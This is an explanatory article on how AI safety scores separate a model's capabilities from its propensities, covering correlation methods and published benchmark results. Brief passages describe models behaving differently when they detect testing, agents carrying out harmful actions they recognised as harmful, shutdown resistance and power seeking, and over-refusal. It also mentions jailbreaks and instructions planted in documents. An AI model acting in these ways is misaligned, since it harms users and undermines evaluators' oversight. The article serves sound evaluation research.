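# Telling capability-dependent safety properties of AI models from propensity-based ones

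## Ability, tendency and what a safety score records

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model might cause harm. Developers, academic researchers and government institutes run these tests, mostly on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and then produce text, computer code or actions in response to instructions. The result is usually a number, such as the share of harmful requests that the model declined, and developers publish these numbers when they release a model. The number may depend on what the model is able to do, what it tends to do, or both, so a better number indicates better behaviour only on some tests.

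Suppose a test item has a user tell a model that they want to make a colleague seriously ill without anyone noticing, and ask which common substance would do it. The grader passes any reply that contains no usable help. Three models could pass for different reasons. The first recognises what the user wants and declines. The second tries to help, but knows almost no toxicology and names something harmless. The third misunderstands the request, perhaps because it handles the user's language badly, and replies with general advice on getting along at work.

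The grader records a pass for all three models, so the scores alone don't distinguish them, even though the models could behave very differently a year later. If the developer trains the ignorant model on more chemistry, it will probably give the help it was already trying to give. If the developer improves the confused model's command of the language, it might help or decline, since its earlier reply didn't show which it would do once it understood the request. Only the model that declined has given any evidence of a disposition to decline, and a single reply is weak evidence.

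A failing score is just as hard to interpret. A model may give out dangerous information because the user presented the question as homework and the model did not recognize its purpose, or it may have recognized the purpose and helped anyway. Better comprehension would fix only the first problem.

### Capability and propensity

A capability, or ability, is something a model can do when it tries. Here "tries" means that the testers have chosen instructions, examples and tools that bring out the best performance they can get, whether or not the model makes any inner effort. A propensity, or tendency, is something the model can do and tends to do in a given kind of situation. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) defines propensity more abstractly in its glossary, as a property of a system that makes a particular behaviour more likely.

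Testers don't observe ability or tendency directly. They observe performance, usually on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, so that different models face the same test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats a warning from cognitive science, where researchers distinguish competence (the underlying capacity) from performance (how that capacity shows on one occasion). A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. A language model may fail a task because of the format of the prompt or a limit on the length of its output. It may also answer a multiple-choice question correctly by guessing. So a single result, whether a failure or a success, does not establish whether the model has the ability.

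Two kinds of capability matter especially for safety. A prerequisite capability is an ability that safe behaviour requires, such as recognising that a request is harmful. A dangerous capability is an ability that someone, or the model itself, could use to cause serious harm, such as expert knowledge of pathogens. The same knowledge can contribute to both. A model that knows which laboratory steps make a virus more dangerous is better able both to spot a disguised request for those steps and to answer it.

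Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference between capability and propensity into mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard model from the theory of testing, in which the probability of success on an item is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the level of the ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the item, and $a$ sets how steeply the probability climbs as ability passes difficulty. At $\theta = b$ the chance of success is one half. The curve only ever rises, so more ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

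$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big).$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of an acceptable band, and $A$ scales the curve so that its peak reaches 1. In the full version, the slope $a$ is also steeper for narrow bands. Success is likely only inside the band. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve disappears and the formula reduces to the one for a capability.

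Their example is risk aversion. A model must choose among 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. On average these are worth 10, 15 and 5 dollars. An over-cautious model takes the certain 10 and a reckless one gambles on the 500, and both earn less on average than a model in between, which takes the 50% chance of 30. A model could make either mistake even if it can do the arithmetic.

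The tendency to decline requests can also be too weak or too strong. A model that declines too rarely helps people do harm, and one that declines too often turns away harmless questions, a fault that researchers call over-refusal. A test made up only of harmful requests cannot detect over-refusal, so a model that declined every message would get full marks.

### Comparing two scores across models

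To find out whether a safety score follows ability, researchers usually give each model a general capability score, which summarises its results on many ability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, reading and programming. They then check how the two scores vary together across a collection of models.

The familiar tool for such a comparison is the correlation coefficient. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) describes the ordinary version as an average of how consistently the same people deviate from the group's mean on two measures. Rank correlation is simpler and uses only the order of the scores, ignoring the size of the gaps between them. The researcher ranks the models from lowest to highest on general capability, does the same for the safety score, and compares each model's place in the two rankings. This suits benchmarks well, because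 a point on one test is seldom worth the same as a point on another, and ten points near the bottom of a test may be much easier to gain than ten near the top.

A rank correlation runs from −1, where one order is the exact reverse of the other, to +1, where the two orders are identical. A value near 0 means that models ranked higher on one list show little overall tendency to rank either higher or lower on the other. The two scores could still be related. For example, if the safety score rose with capability up to a point and then fell, the rising and falling parts could cancel out.

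Five invented models make the calculation concrete.

| Model | General capability score | Safe outcomes (%) | Unsafe outcomes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 61 | 39 |
| B | 52 | 55 | 45 |
| C | 61 | 72 | 28 |
| D | 70 | 90 | 10 |
| E | 83 | 81 | 19 |

On capability the order from the bottom is A, B, C, D, E. On safe outcomes it is B, A, C, E, D. Four models have moved by one place and C has not moved. When no two models tie, the formula for the rank correlation is

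$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d$ is the difference between a model's two places. The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. In this little group the abler models mostly have the better safety scores. The figure does not explain why. Perhaps the abler models recognise more harmful requests, or perhaps their developers also spent more on safety training.

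The last column of the table gives the same information as the one before it, but reports unsafe outcomes instead of safe ones. Using it changes the rank correlation to −0.8, although the models are the same. To interpret a correlation, the reader therefore needs to know the score orientation, which is whether a higher number means safer or more able. The simplest convention is that higher means safer, so a researcher subtracts a rate of lies or harmful answers from 100% before comparing it with anything. Tests of dangerous capability need special care because their raw scores count correct answers, so a higher number means a more able model and, other things being equal, a more dangerous one.

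### Maximum and typical performance

Psychologists distinguished what people can do from what they typically do long before anyone tested language models. They usually credit the distinction to Lee Cronbach, an American psychologist who worked on educational and mental testing. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, trace it to his writings of 1949 and 1960, and quote the second edition of his *Essentials of psychological testing* (1960). Cronbach divided the tests that employers use to select staff into two kinds. A test of maximum performance, such as an intelligence test or a test of job knowledge, encourages candidates to earn the best score they can. A test of typical performance measures "not what the person can do but what he does". His example was courtesy. An employer cares whether an employee stays courteous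 in daily work, when she is not on her best behaviour.

Tests of ability and tests of tendency need different conditions. Ackerman (2018), in *The Search for Personality–Intelligence Relations*, points out that an intelligence test puts people under strong situational pressure, with time limits and a controlled room, which limits how much personal preference can show. A personality test measures how someone usually behaves across many situations where the pressure is weak. The same trait can be measured in both ways. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* gives the example of two people, one assertive and talkative on most days and the other only moderately so. With enough motivation, the quieter person might outdo the talkative one. Ranking them by typical behaviour would then give a different order from ranking them by upper limit, though both rankings would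 be correct.

In 1988, Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli extended the distinction from selection tests to job performance. According to Klehe and Latham, they held that performance is typical when people don't know they are being evaluated, aren't told to do their best, and are observed over a long period. Performance is maximum when people know they are being evaluated, are told to do their best, and have to keep up the effort only briefly. They also acknowledged that the two are ends of a continuum.

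Two points from this older work apply to AI. First, typical performance still depends partly on ability. An employee who is courteous all week is drawing on social skill as well as a wish to be courteous, so a measure of what somebody does is never a pure measure of inclination. Second, people should not know they are being evaluated when their typical performance is measured. Some models can recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If they then behave differently, testers will see something closer to Cronbach's best behaviour than to how they usually behave. The analogy is limited because a change of instructions can shift a language model's behaviour a good deal, whereas a job candidate brings one fairly settled character to the test.

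### How the split entered AI evaluation

The split took an influential form in AI in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. The paper addresses harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It proposes that developers use dangerous-capability evaluations to establish how far a model is capable of causing extreme harm, and alignment evaluations to establish how far it has the propensity to do so.

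Deception illustrates the difference between ability and tendency. Shevlane and colleagues list it among the dangerous capabilities, meaning the skill of constructing believable falsehoods, predicting how a lie will affect a listener, and keeping track of what to withhold. Whether a model with that skill tends to deceive people is a separate question. They want alignment evaluations to look for behaviours such as resisting shutdown, seeking power, and pursuing long-term goals that neither the developer nor the user supplied.

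"Model evaluation for extreme risks" proposes that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own tendencies are bad. Developers can then act on evidence of what a model can do before they have evidence about its tendencies, which is harder to get. A model with such capabilities still counts as highly dangerous even if tests of its tendencies are reassuring, so its developer would still need strong controls against misuse and strong assurance that it will behave as intended.

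The scheme fits prerequisite capabilities less well. Shevlane and colleagues count resistance to malicious users as part of alignment evaluation, but a model can resist malicious users only if it recognises their malice. They excluded the risks of plain incompetence because, they said, existing tests of accuracy and robustness already covered them. That was reasonable for a paper about extreme risks, but it leaves out models that would have refused a request if they had understood it, which matters when interpreting an everyday refusal score.

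"Propensity" now often replaces "alignment" in this contrast. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, prefer it as the more flexible and less loaded word. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires providers to examine propensities as well as capabilities.

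### Three groups of safety property

With prerequisite capabilities added, safety properties fall into three groups, though many actual benchmarks mix them and sorting one takes some care.

Some safety properties depend on a model's capability. For example, a model can't recognise that a request is harmful unless it understands the request. Scores for these properties should rise as models become more capable. That rise is real progress, but it doesn't show what a model does once it has recognised the harm.

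Other properties are tendencies, such as lying under pressure. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that the listener take it as true. By this definition, a model can be honest but wrong because it is poorly informed, and a well-informed model can still lie. There is no good reason to expect greater ability alone to determine whether a model is honest.

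The remaining properties are dangerous capabilities, such as expert knowledge of pathogens, which WMDP is meant to measure as part of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. Raw scores for these properties should rise with general capability, so a low score may mean only that the model is weak.

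## Sorting a safety property before measuring it

A researcher can often predict how a safety score will relate to capability before running any test, by asking two questions about an imaginary model. The ability question is whether the property would improve, worsen or stay the same if the model's ability rose while its tendencies stayed fixed. The tendency question is whether the property would change if the model's tendencies changed while its ability stayed fixed.

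### The ability question and the tendency question

For the ability question, suppose a developer teaches a model more chemistry, or a language it used to handle badly, without changing how it responds to what it understands. If the model's rule was to decline every request it recognised as harmful, it still follows that rule, but it declines more requests because it recognises more of them as harmful. Keeping tendencies fixed has to mean keeping such a rule fixed, because a more capable model will understand situations that the earlier one could not, and it has no past behaviour in those situations to preserve.

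The tendency question concerns a model that keeps all its knowledge and skill but becomes more eager to please, or more cautious. Experimenters can come close to creating this situation. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave twelve models written instructions that pushed a tendency up or down in graded steps, then set them multiple-choice questions easy enough that ability should not decide the result. In one of their illustrations, a model that prefers red chooses between two pots of money. If the red pot holds 100 dollars and the blue pot 101, even a slight preference for red makes the model choose wrongly, although it can tell which number is larger. If the blue pot holds 200 dollars, only a much stronger preference leads to the wrong choice.

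The measured tendencies mostly matched the instructions closely. One model, Llama 3.2, still tended not to answer questions beyond its knowledge even when the instructions encouraged it to, and the researchers could not tell whether it was resisting the instructions or unable to follow them. Ability can therefore affect the results even in an experiment designed to exclude its influence.

The answers to the two questions sort properties into four groups. If changing tendencies has little effect on a property, it is a prerequisite capability when raising ability improves it and a dangerous capability when raising ability makes it worse. If only changing tendencies affects it, it is a propensity. If both affect it, it is a mixture, and a single score won't mean much until a researcher splits the property. Occasionally neither affects the score, which then probably reflects something outside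 the model, such as a filter that blocks some requests before they reach it.

When the answers are unclear, it helps to ask whether a model that tried would reliably succeed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes this test of capability from philosophy. Almost any chat model that tries to decline a request will succeed, since one sentence is enough, so a model that understands a harmful request and still helps isn't doing so for lack of skill. But a model may try hard to recognise a disguised request and still fail.

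### Eight properties and their predicted signs

The table applies both questions to eight properties. The last column gives the predicted sign of the capabilities correlation, which is the rank correlation between general capability and safety scores. A higher safety score always means safer, so the sycophancy score counts answers free of flattery and the weapons score counts wrong answers.

| Property | Raise ability only | Change tendencies only | Group | Predicted sign |
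|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | Improves | Little change | Prerequisite capability | + |
| Recognising a harmful request | Improves | Little change | Prerequisite capability | + |
| Refusing a request recognised as harmful | Stays the same | Moves | Propensity | None required |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | Improves | Moves | Mixture, mostly knowledge | + |
| Honesty | Stays the same | Moves | Propensity | None required |
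| Sycophancy | Stays the same | Moves | Propensity | None required |
| Resisting instructions planted in a document | Could go either way | Moves | Mixture | None until split |
| Knowledge useful for weapons | Worsens | Little change | Dangerous capability | − |

The label depends on what the researcher claims the test measures. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, describe a test item that casts the model as a babysitter who must choose between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. A model that knows what people approve of can pick the right answer whatever it would do in practice. If the score is taken to measure how well a model predicts human moral judgments, it belongs in the first row of the table. Some researchers read such scores as evidence of how a model will behave, which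 is a claim about a propensity. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that this inference is weak, especially for agents, which are models with tools that let them act on their own. An agent has to work out what is going on from a stream of emails, files and messages, and it can choose from many more actions than the two offered in the test item.

To avoid common misconceptions, a model needs both knowledge and the tendency to use it. Asked whether people use only a tenth of their brains, a model has to know that they don't and say so instead of repeating the popular belief. The predicted sign in the table is positive because a model without the knowledge will usually fail whatever its tendencies, and models differ widely in knowledge. The prediction would be less reliable for a group of models that all knew the answers.

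Resistance to planted instructions is harder to predict from capability. An attacker hides a command in a web page or an email, and a model reads it while working on a user's task. A more capable model should be better at telling what the user wants from text in a document. But it is also better at carrying out commands, including the attacker's, so a weak model may pass the test only because it can't do what the attacker wants. The researcher would need to score the ability to recognize planted commands separately from the ability to carry them out before predicting whether resistance rises or falls with capability.

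For the three propensities, the answer to the ability question is only that greater ability alone should not change them. Real models differ in more than ability. A company that builds more capable models may also spend more on training them to be honest, and honesty would then rise with capability. It may also train them harder to win users' approval, and sycophancy would rise. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named for the practice of presenting a gain in general capability as progress in safety, found that more capable models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. Sycophancy is still a propensity, and would remain one if the trend reversed. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post that accompanied the paper, suggests that the trend may reverse, because truthfulness scores followed capability more closely as models improved.

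A zero correlation with capability is not the goal for a propensity either. A bad test with mostly noisy scores will usually show a correlation near zero, and Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation doesn't necessarily reflect on a benchmark's quality. They do recommend benchmarks that don't follow capability, because these help researchers find problems that ordinary progress won't remove. But the accompanying post describes the ideal as training methods that tie as many safety properties as possible to capability. If such a method worked for honesty, more capable models would also be more honest and the correlation would be strongly positive, but honesty would still be a propensity.

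The plus and minus signs in the table also rest on the assumption that more capable models have not had very different safety training. A commenter on the post pointed out that developers might start removing weapons knowledge from their newest models. More capable models could then have less of it, which would turn the minus sign into a plus even though the knowledge would be as dangerous as before. One of the paper's authors replied that the correlations do not establish causation, and suggested comparing models made with the same mix of training techniques.

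### Why some dependence on capability is legitimate

Suppose a new model detects twice as many disguised requests for poisons as its predecessor, entirely because it is better at chemistry. If it declines the requests it detects, fewer people will get help with poisoning someone, so the gain matters even though it came from better chemistry. Similarly, a hospital that teaches its nurses more pharmacology should have fewer dosing errors, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the nurses had become kinder. A developer makes the same mistake when it reports a gain in moral knowledge or in recognition as an improvement in the model's character.

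Ren and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which developers should claim improved safety only when it has improved by more than general gains in capability would produce. That is a sensible rule for deciding which research deserves credit or funding, since a problem that shrinks as models improve needs less special effort. But an improvement that comes from general capability is still real. They accept that if a sound safety test closely tracks capability, more capable models will probably have more of the property it measures.

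A gain in a prerequisite capability can also come with a new danger. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* that GPT-5 may count as less safe than the much weaker GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. Better recognition is progress on one property, but if it came from knowledge that also helps with misuse, the model as a whole may have become more dangerous.

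The argument must also account for capable models that recognise harm and help anyway. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks such as completing a booking, in which an agent had to combine facts from several screens to see that the last click would do harm. The agents carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful actions. The researchers also showed the same models the same pages and asked whether to proceed or stop. The models answered "stop" for 81% to 89% of the harms that they went on to commit. On these figures, better recognition of the kind this question measures could have prevented at most 11% to 19% of the harms committed.

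However, recognition may be worse during a task than on request. In *SEAM*, agents that acted without first reasoning step by step read the relevant facts but did not combine them. That looks partly like a failure of ability, or at least a failure to use it unprompted. Agents that reasoned first did combine the facts but still confirmed the action, which is much better evidence of a bad tendency.

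*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) found a similar gap in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The models clearly identified a harm as wrong but still gave guidance on causing it in 4% of cases about trafficking, 39% of those about labour and 79% of those about surveillance. Recognition alone evidently did not stop the models from helping. Some of the 79% may still reflect poor recognition, because a model can condemn surveillance in general but fail to recognise that a practical request to design a system is an instance of it.

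*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that a model's internal representation of whether a request is harmful is partly distinct from its representation of whether to refuse. This gives some support for listing recognition and refusal in separate rows of the table. A developer whose model has improved only at recognition can truthfully say that it detects more harmful requests, but needs a separate test before saying that it refuses them.

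### The objection that intuitions are unreliable

Ren and colleagues would distrust any attempt to sort a safety property before measuring it. For several areas of safety research, they wrote out intuitive arguments on both sides, and the opposing arguments often sound equally convincing. For example, smarter AI systems might be more moral, because more intelligent people tend to be more cooperative. Or they might not, because sociopaths can be intelligent and know right from wrong without acting on it. Nobody can choose between these two arguments by reasoning alone.

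The paper's measurements of robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it fail, show how this goes wrong. Scores on tests that use typos and altered wording tended to rise with capability. Scores for resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) did not, although people had made similar arguments about both. The paper also warns of the jangle fallacy, the mistake of thinking two things differ because they have different names.

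The warning also applies to the paper's own way of sorting properties. Ren and colleagues suggested a split between knowledge and propensity to explain why scores on a test of moral knowledge correlated with capability, while scores on tests of sycophancy and of unethical behaviour in text games did not. They added that intuitive distinctions like this, especially untested ones, "should never be relied upon or taken seriously".

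Ren and colleagues are right to object to arguments offered in place of measurement, but sorting a property in advance gives measurement a prediction to test. If moral knowledge is a prerequisite capability, scores for it should rise with general capability across models of widely different ability. If they don't, the label or the test is wrong. The prediction also helps in interpreting the result. A correlation of −0.8 with capability would be alarming for moral knowledge but expected from a working test of weapons knowledge. Ren and colleagues make a similar prediction. They skip the intuitive arguments about weapons knowledge because they consider its correlation with capability obviously negative, and they did measure a negative correlation.

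This reply is weakest for propensities. No particular sign is required for them in the table, so no correlation can refute the label. A researcher has to return to the tendency question, use instructions or training to push the model towards or away from the behaviour, and check whether the score moves. That takes more work than computing a correlation, and if the score doesn't move, the same doubt remains as with Llama 3.2. The results for moral knowledge and sycophancy are also weaker support than they appear, because Ren and colleagues drew their distinction after seeing the numbers.

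Many safety properties depend on both capability and propensity, and published scores often give little help in separating the two. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of outcomes in one of two categories, such as harmful and harmless. Even purpose-built questions can be hard to label. Romero and colleagues generated questions meant to depend on a single propensity, each with an intended range of that propensity within which a model should answer correctly. When a language model judged the range without seeing the intended one, it gave exactly the intended range for 30.5% of the questions and came within one step at both ends for 83.2%.

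A researcher who already knows the result can also choose a label to fit it. Given the robustness scores, they could explain that typos test comprehension, a prerequisite capability, while jailbreaks test a tendency to give in. That explanation may well be correct, but if the results had come out the other way, someone could have argued that seeing through a jailbreak takes intelligence. Researchers can guard against this by writing down the label, the predicted sign and the result that would overturn them before looking at any scores. If they change the label afterwards, they need to test the new one on models they didn't use in deciding to change it.

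## Measuring how closely a safety score follows general capability

After writing down a predicted sign, the researcher measures the correlation between the safety score and general capability. The best-known procedure comes from Ren and colleagues.

### Building the general capability score

Ren and colleagues took each model's results on twelve ability benchmarks, including MMLU (questions from many academic subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MedQA (medical exam questions). They arranged the results in a matrix $B$, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark.

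The raw columns aren't comparable, because scores on one benchmark may run from 25 to 80 and on another from 2 to 40. So they standardised each column, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{B_{ij} - \bar{B}_j}{s_j}.$$

A value of +1 now means that model $i$ is one standard deviation above the average model on benchmark $j$.

The next step is principal component analysis. If each model is a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark, the first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most. Mathematically it is a list of weights $w_j$, one for each benchmark, whose squares add up to 1. Projecting a model onto that direction gives its general capability score:

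$$c_i = \sum_j w_j z_{ij}.$$

With only two benchmarks that correlate at 0.7, both weights would be 0.707. A model one standard deviation above average on one benchmark and half a standard deviation above on the other would score 0.707 × 1.5, or about 1.06. This direction would account for 85% of the variance in the two columns.

With the twelve real benchmarks, the first component accounted for 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations. Among 27 base models, which have only learned to continue text, it accounted for 78.3%. The score discards the rest of the variance, which includes real differences between models. Among chat models, the MATH benchmark fit the general score least well, with a correlation of 0.615, while the other eleven benchmarks all correlated with it above 0.8.

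The scores are relative to the set of models, so adding or removing a model changes every score. Zero is the average of the 26 models. The highest-scoring chat model, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct, got 4.85, and the lowest, a very small Qwen1.5 model, got −7.56. The component's direction is arbitrary, so software may return all the weights with their signs reversed. A researcher should check that the more capable models have the higher scores, since otherwise every correlation will have the wrong sign.

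*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* measures general capability by the first principal component of models' benchmark scores rather than by their average. One of the researchers told a reader that the first component, unlike an average, gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models better, but suspected that an average would give very similar results.

### From two rankings to a correlation

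The researcher then orients the safety score so that higher means safer and computes the rank correlation. Suppose five models have capability ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 5 the most able. If their safety ranks are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, only the two ablest models have swapped places. The squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is

$$1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9.$$

If the safety ranks are 4, 5, 3, 1 and 2, the squared differences are 9, 9, 0, 9 and 9, which add up to 36. The correlation is 1 − 216/120 = −0.8, so the more capable models are mostly the less safe ones.

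Neither result depends on how safe the models are in absolute terms. The correlation would be 0.9 whether the five models passed between 2% and 6% of the safety items or between 92% and 96%.

Ren and colleagues report correlations as percentages, so 82.2% means 0.822. As an example of a high correlation, they cite the 81.5% between mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams. Their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average among chat models. They treat anything below 40% as low, a cutoff based on convention rather than theory.

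They also computed a second correlation, between the safety score and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Where developers had not published a figure, they estimated it as

$$\text{operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens},$$

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens comes out at about $8.4 \times 10^{22}$ operations. They had figures for 21 of the 26 chat models.

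A safety score's correlation with compute doesn't depend on which capability benchmarks the researcher picked. But it adds little independent evidence, because compute and capability rise together. Among base models, the two correlated at 96.5%.

### The 2024 results

The table gives the main results for chat models, along with the signs predicted from the earlier sorting. These open-weight models, such as Llama 2 and Mixtral, date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

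| Benchmark | What it tests | Predicted sign | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations | + | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | + | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | + | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts written to get around refusals | None until split | −28.4% to −42.8% | −9.2% to −22.5% |
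| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | None required | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | None required | −66.8% | −66.8% |

MT-Bench scores reflect a mixture of capability and propensity. They should rise with capability because more capable models give better answers, but a change in tone or eagerness can also affect how well people like those answers.

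All three positive predictions match the results, and so does the negative one for weapons knowledge, though the results came before the predictions.

The sycophancy result is harder to explain. The correlation was almost the same among base models, at −65.6%, as among chat models. More capable chat models may have had more training to please users, but that can't explain the result for base models, which have had no such training. Perhaps it takes some skill to work out which answer the user would like, and weaker models appear less sycophantic because they can't do it. If so, this test partly measures ability, although sycophancy itself is a tendency.

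The MACHIAVELLI correlation of −49.9% is further from zero than Ren and colleagues' own 40% threshold, although they describe it as low. It still deserves little weight, because MACHIAVELLI scores barely differed between models.

The jailbreak results depend heavily on whether the researcher tests base models or chat models. Among base models, the correlations with capability ran from −61.5% to −79.2%, about twice as strong as among chat models. The tests count an attack as blocked whenever the model fails to produce the harmful content, so a base model may pass because it can't write working malicious code. Refusal training may weaken the correlation among chat models by leading some of the more capable ones to refuse. Correlations for ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench were 11 to 15 points lower among base models but still high, which fits the paper's claim that its analysis doesn't change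 markedly with base models. The claim doesn't hold for jailbreaks or for CrowS-Pairs, a test of social stereotypes, whose correlation was 28.5% among chat models and −31.6% among base models.

The scoring rule can matter as much as the choice of models. When chat models answered the TruthfulQA questions in their own words, the correlation with general capability fell to 32.8% if the grader scored only whether the answer was true. A model can do well under that rule by answering "no comment". When the grader also required the answer to be informative, the correlation rose to 72.9%. The choice of formula had a similar effect for measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Each correlation therefore applies to a particular test and scoring rule, not to truthfulness as a topic.

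### Later models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for analysis. The models range from Llama 2 to GPT-5 nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-flash. The study is only a partial check on the 2024 results because it correlates pairs of benchmarks instead of computing a general capability score.

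When scores were oriented so that higher meant better behaviour, benchmarks of privacy and of unsafe behaviour, including sycophancy and weapons knowledge, had strong negative correlations with capability benchmarks.

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour followed ability benchmarks more closely than they followed benchmarks of other safety concepts. Ignoring signs, their average correlation with ability benchmarks was only 0.04 higher. The difference was 0.04 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.06 among the 26 released later. The researchers counted the result as holding whenever the difference was above zero. Most of the later models were small or mid-sized, so the study gives little information about the most capable systems of 2026.

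One of their examples shows how knowledge can lower a safety score. The fairness test DecodingTrust-Fair asks a model to predict from details such as age, race and education whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and penalises differences between groups in the predictions. A model that knows more about real income inequalities may predict larger differences and get a worse score. Rankings on this test correlated negatively with knowledge benchmarks, and this correlation was stronger than the one with other bias benchmarks.

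The study also found that test format was a confound. Desai and colleagues checked whether two benchmarks correlated more strongly when they shared a concept, such as refusal, or a format, such as multiple choice. Sharing a format predicted correlation better, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for sharing a concept. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests with free-form answers.

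Part of the 81.2% correlation in the 2024 results could come from skill at multiple-choice tests, because most of the twelve ability benchmarks and the version of TruthfulQA in the table are multiple choice. Format can't explain everything, though, since models write free-form answers in MT-Bench and its correlation was nearly as high.

### Release date and partial correlation

Developers have improved both the capabilities and the safety training of their models over time. In a set of models released over several years, the newer ones will therefore tend to be both more capable and safer, even if capability contributes nothing to safety. A reader raised this objection in the discussion of the 2024 paper.

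A partial correlation estimates how much of the relation remains after allowing for a third variable. For safety $S$, capability $C$ and release date $D$, it is

$$\rho_{SC \cdot D} = \frac{\rho_{SC} - \rho_{SD}\,\rho_{CD}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{SD}^2)(1-\rho_{CD}^2)}}.$$

Suppose safety and capability correlate at 0.7, and each correlates at 0.8 with release date. If date were the only link between them, their expected correlation would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The partial correlation is the excess over that, 0.7 − 0.64 = 0.06, divided by the share of variation in each score that date leaves unexplained, 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The result is about 0.17, so among models of about the same age, the more capable ones would be only slightly safer, despite the original correlation of 0.7.

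The result is sensitive to the correlations with date. The partial correlation would be 0.41 if both were 0.7 instead of 0.8, and −0.58 if both were 0.9. A few dozen models are too few to estimate a correlation to within 0.1, so the partial correlation needs an uncertainty range.

Release date is also only a stand-in for safety training, which differs between companies in the same year. If richer companies spend more on both capability and safety, this still raises the partial correlation between the two. Comparing only models with the same training, as one of the authors suggested, largely avoids this problem, especially if the models come from one family and differ mainly in size.

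The confound is probably less serious for the 2024 results than for a comparison of models released over many years. The sample's eight Qwen1.5 chat models came out within about three months of one another, yet their capability scores run from −7.56 to 2.46, most of the range of the whole sample. Much of the variation in capability therefore came from model size rather than release date.

### Which models, and how many

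Someone who wants a low correlation can get one by choosing which models to include. The same reader pointed out that including more models with special safety training could artificially lower the correlation. An author agreed that the correlation depends on the set of models and added that it also depends on which capability benchmarks are used.

Testing only models of similar capability can have the same effect, even when no one intends to mislead. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, the most capable model scored lower on safety than the second most capable, so a researcher who tested only those two would get a correlation of −1.

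Models from the same developer share much of their training data and methods, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. The 26 chat models came from only eight developers, and almost a third were Qwen1.5 models. If Qwen's developer trained its larger models differently from its smaller ones, that choice could affect the whole correlation.

Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families of models. They draw families at random, allowing repeats, and recompute the correlation using every model in each family they draw. They repeat this many times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results shows how much the correlation depends on which families are in the sample. A simpler check is to leave out one developer at a time and see whether the correlation changes much.

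Small samples can produce strong correlations by chance. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and 16 of those have a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, with the models' capability ranking. So a safety test unrelated to capability would show a correlation that strong about 13% of the time. This also happens with real data. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety scores on seven models, which shrank to +0.02 on 18 models.

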